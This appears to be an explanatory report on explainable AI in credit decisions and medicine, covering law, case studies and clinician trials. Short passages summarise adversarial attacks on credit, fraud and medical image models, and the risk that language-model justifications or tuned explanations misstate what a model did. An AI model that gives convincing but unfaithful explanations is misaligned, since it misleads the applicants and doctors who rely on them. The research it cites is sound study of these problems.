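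Changes in how lenders record payments can have a similar effect. In spring 2020, US unemployment rose above 14%, yet the average FICO score, a widely used credit score, went up from 703 in 2019 to 710 in 2020. One reason is that many lenders let borrowers pause their payments, and Congress generally required them to keep reporting those accounts as up to date. So a clean recent record was weaker evidence that someone could repay. An explanation of a single prediction would not have revealed this, because it could have correctly identified the clean record as a factor in the model's prediction both before and after the change.

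Lenders can also cause the shift themselves. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they relied mainly on details that investors could see and ignored other signs of risk. A default model fitted to the earlier years then predicted too few defaults among some later borrowers, because they were riskier than earlier borrowers with the same details on the form.

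Applicants adapt too. Some Americans pay a stranger with an old, well-kept credit card account to add them as an authorised user, because the account's history may then appear in their own credit file. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants have an old account and 5% of them default, while 15% of the other 400 do. If 200 of those 400 buy their way onto an old account, the default rate among people with old accounts rises to

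(600 × 5% + 200 × 15%) / 800 = 7.5%.

The purchase made nobody more likely to repay, so the cue became less useful. Repaying a debt, by contrast, usually does make a borrower safer. A lender worried about gaming therefore has a better reason to drop cues that are easy to fake than to keep all its reasons secret.

A third problem is that a model can discriminate without ever receiving a protected trait such as race or sex. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) warns that seemingly neutral data can stand in for these traits. It also notes that researchers have tried scoring people by their social networks. Suppose a model subtracts 0.10 from the score of everyone in one district, which is home to 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another. The average penalty is 0.08 for the first group and 0.02 for the second.

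A refusal notice that cites the applicant's address would accurately state the model's reason, but she could not tell from it that the model treats the two groups differently. Detecting this requires comparing many applicants and knowing which group each belongs to. Since July 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has made this easier by letting companies process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

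### Small changes to an application

A small change can flip a decision even when the model is not brittle. Any lender with a cut-off of 0.45 will refuse someone who scores 0.449 and approve someone who scores 0.451. Better signs of brittleness are a score that jumps after a trivial change or moves in the wrong direction. The German loan model's score moved in the wrong direction, since the model refused an applicant but would have approved a request for 2.8% more money.

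Researchers have also tried to fool such models. Ghamizi and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, tested a real bank's scoring system and found thousands of valid applications that fooled it. Adding such examples to the training data made the system more robust. Cartella and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted attacks designed for images to fraud detection and succeeded every time in their experiments. Both studies show that models can be fooled even when their data is a short table, but neither measures how often real applicants or criminals succeed, who seldom know as much about the model as a researcher does.

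The fixed meaning of each column makes an attack harder, since a lender can check many of the entries and an applicant controls only a few. Some entries also have to agree with each other. A loan of £10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly payment of

£10,000 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01⁻³⁶) = £332.

If an attacker changes the payment to £320 and nothing else, a simple check will catch the change. An attack therefore has to search among combinations of values that could really occur, as the attack by Ghamizi and colleagues did.

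Fraud models have less of this protection because the criminal chooses the amount, time and shop for each payment, and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The criminal can spread these attempts across many stolen cards, whereas a lender would notice 50 loan applications from one person.

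### The duty in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a consumer's complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days.

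The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. The lender cannot simply reply that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds more detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment will puzzle the applicant.
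- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" can be enough.

A lender's duties to explain a credit refusal apply whether an employee, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. In effect, the lender must provide a short feature attribution in words, stating the factors that actually led to the refusal.

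The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed lenders' use of complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lenders had to give precise reasons for refusing credit even if their model was so complex that they could not identify those reasons themselves.

Under a later CFPB circular (2023), a lender could not tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if it did not match the real reason. For example, if a model refused someone because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable.

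CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau's head, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

The withdrawal did not change ECOA, Regulation B or the official commentary. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused an applicant still breaks the rule, because it cannot give the applicant specific and accurate reasons. But applicants have lost a regulator's explicit statement of this, and lenders are probably under less pressure to comply.

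### The GDPR and two judgments on credit scores

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In these two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

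Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles an applicant refused credit by a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, so scholars long disagreed about whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the EU has since settled much of this in two cases about credit agencies. The first, decided on 7 December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency whose scores many lenders use. After a lender refused a person credit, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

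The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, an applicant could be left with no explanation, because the lender would owe her one it could not give and the agency would owe her nothing. Article 22 may still not apply to a lender that treats the score as one minor factor among many.

The case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, was about what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough.

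The Court suggested that a company might meet this standard by telling the applicant how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court also ruled that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

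The 2025 judgment makes some earlier decisions look too narrow. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam and a federal court in Austria had required companies to disclose only how much each factor weighs across all cases. That would not tell an applicant what happened to her own data. Some authorities had already asked for more. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income, and had then given him only general information about its scoring.

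### The consumer credit directive

Since 20 November 2026, Directive 2023/2225 has given applicants for ordinary consumer loans in the EU a more direct route to an explanation. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Each country implements it through its own legislation, so the details can vary.

Article 18(8) applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be the sole basis for the decision, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the result. The applicant can ask for

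- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to give her own point of view
- a review of the assessment and the decision by a person.

The directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it bans them from using data from social networks. This makes some inputs unlawful even if they predict repayment well.

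How much a lender must reveal about the "logic" is still unclear. Górski lists possibilities ranging from disclosing only the lender's use of AI to disclosing the full mathematical formula. The GDPR uses almost the same wording, so courts will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which rules out both extremes.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect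 financial fraud.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the requirements on accuracy and robustness. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the article's wording did not change.

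Two other provisions make it doubtful that a refused applicant can rely on it now:

1. Article 86 depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the part that the EU postponed.
2. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to companies using a high-risk system from before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly after that date.

An applicant could answer the first point by arguing that the Act already lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The second point is harder to answer because all scoring systems in use in December 2026 predate December 2027. The most natural reading is therefore that Article 86 does not yet bind the lenders that use them, though no court has ruled on this.

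The exemption may last well beyond 2027. According to the preamble of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, a company may keep selling new copies of an older system without extra duties as long as its design stays the same. A lender could therefore keep using an old model outside the Act while the economy grows less like the one in the model's training data. If retraining the model counted as a significant change in its design, the lender would have a reason to delay it.

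There is also the practical obstacle that several countries had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Even when Article 86 takes full effect, it will matter less in lending than its title suggests, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the consumer credit directive instead. This is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive does not cover mortgages. The GDPR may not help mortgage applicants either if an employee really made the decision, so Article 86 could still apply in those cases.

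### Canada's rules for banks

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. When it takes effect on 1 May 2027, banks and other federally regulated institutions will have to keep track of their models, including AI models, rate how risky each one is, have them reviewed and monitor them in use.

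This deals with brittleness more directly than a refusal notice can. A bank that compares predicted with actual defaults every month has a good chance of noticing that a recession has made its model too optimistic, but an applicant is very unlikely to learn this from her own notice. However, the guideline sets out what the regulator expects of the institutions it supervises and gives a refused applicant no right to reasons.

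### Two refusal notices

The applicant who earns £34,000 and owes £20,000 scored 0.35, and the lender's cut-off is 0.45. Suppose that the lender turns her Shapley values into one notice and her nearest counterfactual into another:

**Notice A.** "We refused your application mainly because of your debts of £20,000, which lowered your score by 0.225 compared with the average applicant. Your income raised it by 0.075."

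**Notice B.** "We would have approved your application if you had earned £43,000 instead of £34,000."

Both are true. The table shows how they would probably fare if she had applied to a US or EU lender.

| Rule | Notice A (Shapley values) | Notice B (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Passes, because it names her debts | Fails, because it leaves out her debts |
| GDPR after the 2025 judgment | Describes what counted, but the numbers need explaining | Shows what would have changed the result, but not how the lender reached it |
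| Consumer credit directive | Leaves out the risks of automated scoring and the right to a review | Also lacks the main factor in the assessment |
| AI Act, Article 86, where it applies | Gives the main element, but not the AI system's role | Gives neither |

Notice B is a problem under Regulation B because her income helped her compared with the average applicant. A higher income would have been enough for approval, but that does not make her income a principal reason for the refusal. The lender could mention that she would also have been approved if she had owed £14,000 instead of £20,000. The notice would then at least point to her debts.

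Notice A depends on the comparison group. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a credit score. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Her income of £34,000 is above the average of £30,000 for all applicants, but if those who only just passed earn £36,000 on average, it is below theirs. A lender using the second method could therefore list income as a reason, while a lender using the first could not, even with the same model and the same applicant.

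Two lenders with different models may give an applicant different reasons for the same decision, and can both be following the law, because each has to report what its own model did.

A better notice would combine the two:

"A computer model scored your application using your income and debts. We refused it mainly because your debts of £20,000 are high. If your debts had been £14,000 and your income the same, you would have passed. The model can be wrong about individual people. If any of these figures is wrong or we have missed something important, you can tell us and ask an employee to review the decision."

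This explanation should satisfy Regulation B and comes close to what the EU rules require. It contains no decimals, but the lender needs the Shapley values and the counterfactual to write it honestly. It is easy to write only because this model uses two entries. With 500 entries, many related, the lender would have to group them before naming a few principal reasons, and careless grouping could hide the reason that mattered.

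### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times the credit limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Other couples, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and his wife, reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits.

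The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one holds the cards and the other is only an authorised user.

The bank could also tell the department which factors had affected the credit limits of the people who complained, such as their credit scores, debts and missed payments. But customers had struggled to get these reasons, and the department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. By then, the public had been hearing for more than a year that the card's algorithm was sexist.

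ECOA would probably not have helped these customers. A lender must give reasons when it refuses credit, or refuses to lend roughly the amount someone asked for. If someone applies for a card without naming an amount, gets a low limit and uses the card, that usually isn't a refusal in the legal sense.

Prompt explanations might not have kept the customers' trust. A wife who learned that her short credit history was the reason might still have found the result unfair. An explanation of her own result also couldn't have shown that the bank treated women equally, which took an analysis of hundreds of thousands of applications. But it would have given her something to check and correct, unlike "it's just the algorithm".

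### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Górski argues that lenders should stop offering consumers technical explanations and justify their decisions instead. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP meet the needs of the engineers who build and debug models.
2. Applicants need knowledge they can act on, either to improve their chances or to contest the decision.
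3. Weights, scores and heat maps do not give most people that knowledge, and neither does the mere fact that the lender used AI.
4. A right to explanation that lenders can satisfy with such material is therefore a "regulatory fiction", and courts should read it as a right to a justification.

The argument depends on the difference between reaching a decision and justifying it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to her conclusion, but nobody expects her to describe her mood or which neurons fired when she decided. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank using an outside credit score should meet the same standard, so its letter should set out the facts of the application, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that leads from these to the decision.

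Some evidence supports the third step. In earlier studies that Górski cites, including his own, lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and tax lawyers found such explanations unlike anything they normally work with. But those studies tested raw output on lawyers, so they are weak evidence of how a loan applicant would understand a plain sentence based on that output. The combined notice above contains no weights, and the applicant could act on it.

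A justification also has an advantage over a technical explanation because it must give grounds for thinking the refusal was right. The work on contestability showed that an account of the model's behaviour cannot do this alone. If the lender writes that people with debts like hers often fail to repay, the applicant can ask for the evidence or point out that she has since paid off half of her debt.

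The main objection is that a justification can hide what the model did. Suppose the model refused an applicant because of her address. The lender notices in her file that she owes 59% of her annual income and writes that it does not lend to people who owe more than half. The letter would be clear and persuasive, but if she acted on it and repaid her debts, she still would not get the loan. The letter would also breach Regulation B, because her debt was not the reason the model refused her.

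Judges can rationalise too, but an appeal court can check whether the reasons support the ruling, and other parties can hold the court to those reasons in later cases. An auditor could test the lender's reasons in a similar way. Suppose 200 other applicants owed more than half their income and the model approved 90 of them. The lender's stated rule cannot have decided these cases. The auditor would need to examine the model to find out why it approved 90 applicants and refused 110, and a feature attribution might well point to their addresses.

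Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications for refusing credit from the case file and the output of explanation tools, but he acknowledges that they can produce convincing text that is false. To guard against this, he plans to add logical rules that encode what experts know about how the scoring system works. These rules would help only if they match the scoring model's real behaviour, and testing that requires the same technical methods he wants to keep out of the refusal letter.

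A lender can therefore follow Górski's advice about the letter and still explain the model. It can write to the applicant in ordinary language about her debts and her options, provided that her debts did lower her score. It can keep the attributions and test results for the regulator or court that has to check.

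## Healthcare: explanations for clinicians and patients

A doctor usually sees a model's prediction before anyone acts on it, so an explanation could stop a mistake in time, which is rarely possible in a moving car. The explanation only helps if it reveals the fault and the doctor responds to it. Researchers have found serious faults by looking inside medical models, but trials of whether explanations help doctors catch individual mistakes have been less encouraging.

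### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which produced readable if-then rules, learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

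The pattern in the data was real. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that their risk was low only because of the care they got. But the hospitals planned to use the model to decide who could go without that care.

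Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. The model correctly learns the 5% and 10% death rates, ranks the asthmatics as safer, and so recommends sending them home. Following that recommendation would quadruple their risk of dying.

Test accuracy could not have revealed this fault, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same special care. Testing in another hospital would probably have missed it too, since doctors elsewhere also treat asthmatics urgently. Only someone who could read the rule and knew some medicine could have spotted it.

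The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Caruana argues that the networks had probably learned the same pattern. Even if the team had removed it, they could not have known what other bad patterns the rules had failed to expose.

His solution is to make the model itself readable. One type of model he has worked on adds up a separate curve for each entry:

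score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look at each curve, notice that f₂, the asthma term, lowers the predicted risk, and set it to zero. This is safer than leaving asthma out of the training data, because without it the model could learn the same effect from related entries, such as an inhaler prescription.

### COVID-19 models that read the markings

In the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that such models relied on features unrelated to the disease. The models looked accurate but failed when the team tested them on images from new hospitals. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, the unrelated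 features included left and right markers, other annotations and image borders.

The training data made this almost inevitable, because developers had often taken the COVID-19 images from one collection and the healthy ones from another. Anything that identified the collection therefore also indicated the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues found a less extreme version of the same problem with pneumonia.

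DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. If the outside images come from two collections whose markings differ in the same way as those in the training data, a model that relies on the markings will still pass the test.

In both cases, though, researchers found the fault by studying the model at length. A doctor has only a few minutes with a patient and sees one prediction at a time, so she is much less able to spot a fault and may not know the model has one.

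### Altering an image for money

Tampering can also cause faults. Finlayson and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, point out that some people in medicine would profit from fooling a model. American insurers often pay doctors for each procedure and want evidence that it was necessary. If an insurer used a model to check that evidence, a dishonest dermatologist could add invisible noise to a photograph of a harmless mole so that the model classified it as malignant, and then charge for removing it. A company running a drug trial might also want to alter scans so that its drug appeared to work.

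Finlayson and colleagues compare this to the familiar practice of clinics choosing whichever billing codes bring in the most money. But they describe a possible attack, and no real case of someone altering a patient's image to fool a diagnostic model seems to be publicly known. A successful attack would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. On the other hand, a fraudster has easier options, such as sending in a photograph of someone else's mole.

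An explanation is a poor defence here. The noise covers the mole, so a heat map might well highlight the mole and look sensible. The insurer would do better to get the original file directly from the camera.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built faults into a model to test whether explanations protect doctors from them. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

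Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. For some patients they also saw an AI model's scores, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw heat maps as well. Some scores came from a biased model, for example one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
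|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' diagnoses far more than the ordinary model helped them, and heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. Even this improvement may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The biased model's heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which could have alerted the clinicians, but about two thirds of them did not know that a model could be biased in this way. A heat map also can't show that a prediction was based on the patient being over 80. A feature attribution in words could show this, but the trial did not test one.

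*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment on mammograms. In the experiment, 92 radiologists rated how suspicious each breast looked in 15 examinations, making 2,760 decisions. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong, mostly by one point on a five-point scale. In one of the study's two parts, some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could also open a heat map, and some could open both a heat map and a list of the features on which the suggestion was supposedly based.

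The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions whether they were right or wrong, and the explanations did little to change this. Warning other radiologists beforehand about the pitfalls of AI also made little difference. However, a senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, so the experiment shows how people react to plausible heat maps. A real model's heat map might have looked odd enough to raise suspicion.

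### Two studies of melanoma

Explanations might work better if they use doctors' vocabulary. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a network to look for features that dermatologists use, such as thick branching lines or black dots near the edge. If it found at least two, it diagnosed melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. Otherwise, it diagnosed a harmless mole. It then named the features and outlined where it had found them.

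The named features faithfully explain the last step, because the diagnosis follows from them by a simple rule. How the network detects each feature remains opaque.

In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three rounds, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and its explanation. The rounds were at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a clinician diagnosed correctly.

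| Round | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 66.2% |
| AI diagnosis | 72.3% |
| AI diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

The AI's advice clearly helped, but the further 0.9 points from the explanations could easily be chance. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. They trusted the AI just as much when its stated confidence was low (6.96 out of 10) as when it was high (6.95). More trust without better judgement is not obviously a benefit, although clinicians who distrust a good system may stop using it.

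A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with explanations. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This time the difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an image per person. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

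The 2025 study suggests several reasons for the better result. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas in 2024 they also had to rate their confidence and trust. The AI was more accurate (86.5% versus 81%). It also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the earlier version listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones.

The order of the rounds may also explain some of the gain. Everyone saw the images without explanations first, so they could have improved through practice or from seeing the same images again. The researchers think this unlikely, because doctors are known to be bad at recognising medical images they have seen before.

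To make the newer AI more accurate, the team gave the network one output for the diagnosis and a separate one for the features. The diagnosis no longer had to follow from the features it named, so there was less reason to think the explanations were faithful than with those of 2024. Even so, they accompanied a larger gain in accuracy. An explanation that describes the mole accurately may help a dermatologist even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

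### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

An average across all images hides what happens when the AI is wrong. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to critics of the first melanoma study, provides counts that can be used to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The percentages below compare the same clinicians working alone and after seeing the AI's diagnosis and explanation.

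| AI's diagnosis | Number of decisions | Clinicians right when alone | Clinicians right with AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,212 | 70.4% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 296 | 49.3% | 34.1% |

When the AI gave wrong advice, the share of cases the clinicians got right fell from half to a third, despite the explanations. The AI also tended to fail on images that the clinicians found difficult, which makes its mistakes harder for doctors to catch.

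These counts show the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Comparing the second and third rounds isolates the effect of the explanation. Of the 359 decisions where the AI was right and the clinician had at first been wrong, 189 were right with the plain diagnosis and 199 with the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the share of clinicians who agreed with it rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people slightly more likely to agree with the AI in general, with little sign that they helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

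In Wies and colleagues' study, the 15 most accurate clinicians made 26 mistakes alone and 38 with the AI's help, while the 20 least accurate improved a lot. Chance explains part of this. Each clinician saw only about 14 images, so some of the best had been lucky in the first round and would probably have done worse in any later one. But the best clinicians were also right 87% of the time on their own, compared with 80% for the AI, so its advice had little to offer them.

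### Reasons from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a language model to explain a diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and asked them to type in a diagnosis based on a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

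The step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but both of these gains could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes.

The figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this:

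| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The list of five did badly because radiologists mostly accepted its first entry even when it was wrong. Perhaps a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. But step-by-step reasoning was no better than a plain diagnosis at helping radiologists reject wrong advice (30.4% versus 30.6%). They also accepted 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, which suggests they did not check the reasoning very closely.

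Some of the advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. All else being equal, that difference could explain up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between those two groups. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. It still had an advantage in a separate analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for the model's mistakes. The benefit of the explanation itself is therefore plausible but uncertain.

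### Explanations adjusted to please doctors

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained the insulin doses that a neural network recommends for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They used a relative of Shapley values that also gives credit to pairs of entries. Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, and a panel of three specialists supplied the reference answers.

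| | Average error in units of insulin | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Showing clinicians an AI-suggested dose with an explanation led to a significant improvement over no AI, but not over showing them the dose alone. Most of the benefit went to clinicians with one to three years of experience.

In ten further cases, the team secretly replaced the explanations with nonsense by shuffling which entry had which effect. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. The recommended doses still came from the real model, so bad explanations alone could cancel the benefit of good advice. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may only mean that people reasonably felt less sure.

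The good explanations had a weakness too. Specialists had found many of the original ones medically wrong, so the team changed the method to minimise

mismatch with the model + λ · conflict with medical rules.

In one case, a patient's blood sugar rose after his lunchtime insulin dropped from 6 units to 3. According to the original explanation, this lowered the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense, whereas the revised explanation had it raising the dose. Across the cases the specialists reviewed, the share of items they judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

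But if the network really did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation was faithful and the revised one hid a fault in the network. Applying the same penalty to the pneumonia model would have removed the asthma rule from the explanation but left it in the model. Medical rules are better used to check explanations for signs of trouble, or to retrain the model, than to correct the explanations doctors see.

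### Why the trials disagree

The overall effect of an AI's advice depends on how often it is right. In the first melanoma study, clinicians gained 11.6 points when the AI was right and lost 15.2 when it was wrong, and it was right 80.4% of the time:

0.804 × 11.6 − 0.196 × 15.2 = +6.3 points.

If clinicians kept reacting in the same way, the benefit would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 57%. At 50%, the accuracy of the mark-reading model in hospital B, they would do almost 2 points worse than with no AI. The same behavior by doctors can therefore lead to a benefit in a trial with an accurate AI and harm in a trial with many planted mistakes.

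The measured benefit also depends on the comparison. Step-by-step reasoning gave a gain of 12.2 points over no help, but only 7.2 points over a plain diagnosis. Only the second comparison measures the effect of explanations, and on that comparison the two melanoma studies found gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points.

Experience does not consistently explain the differences. Junior clinicians gained most in the insulin study, people who used dermoscopy regularly gained slightly more in the first melanoma study, and years of experience made no difference in the second.

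The kind of explanation probably matters more. Heat maps helped little in either trial that paired them with wrong advice. Named features and written reasoning, which a doctor can compare with what she sees, gave more promising results. But no trial compared all three, and every trial used prepared cases in which a mistake could not hurt anyone.

### What the US regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

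- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition comes closest in these rules to requiring explanations, but it only affects which software is exempt from regulation as a device. A program that lists treatment options for pneumonia from published guidelines can be exempt. Because the melanoma and X-ray models analyse images, they are not eligible for the exemption, however well their predictions are explained.

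To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Much of this describes the software in general, but the agency adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic applied to each patient. It also suggests that some developers test whether users can understand the information, but it does not ask any developer to test whether the explanation is faithful.

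The FDA guidance addresses the main problem in the trials, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from a machine, which it calls automation bias. This tendency gets worse under time pressure, and the FDA reasons that a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions therefore does not meet the last condition.

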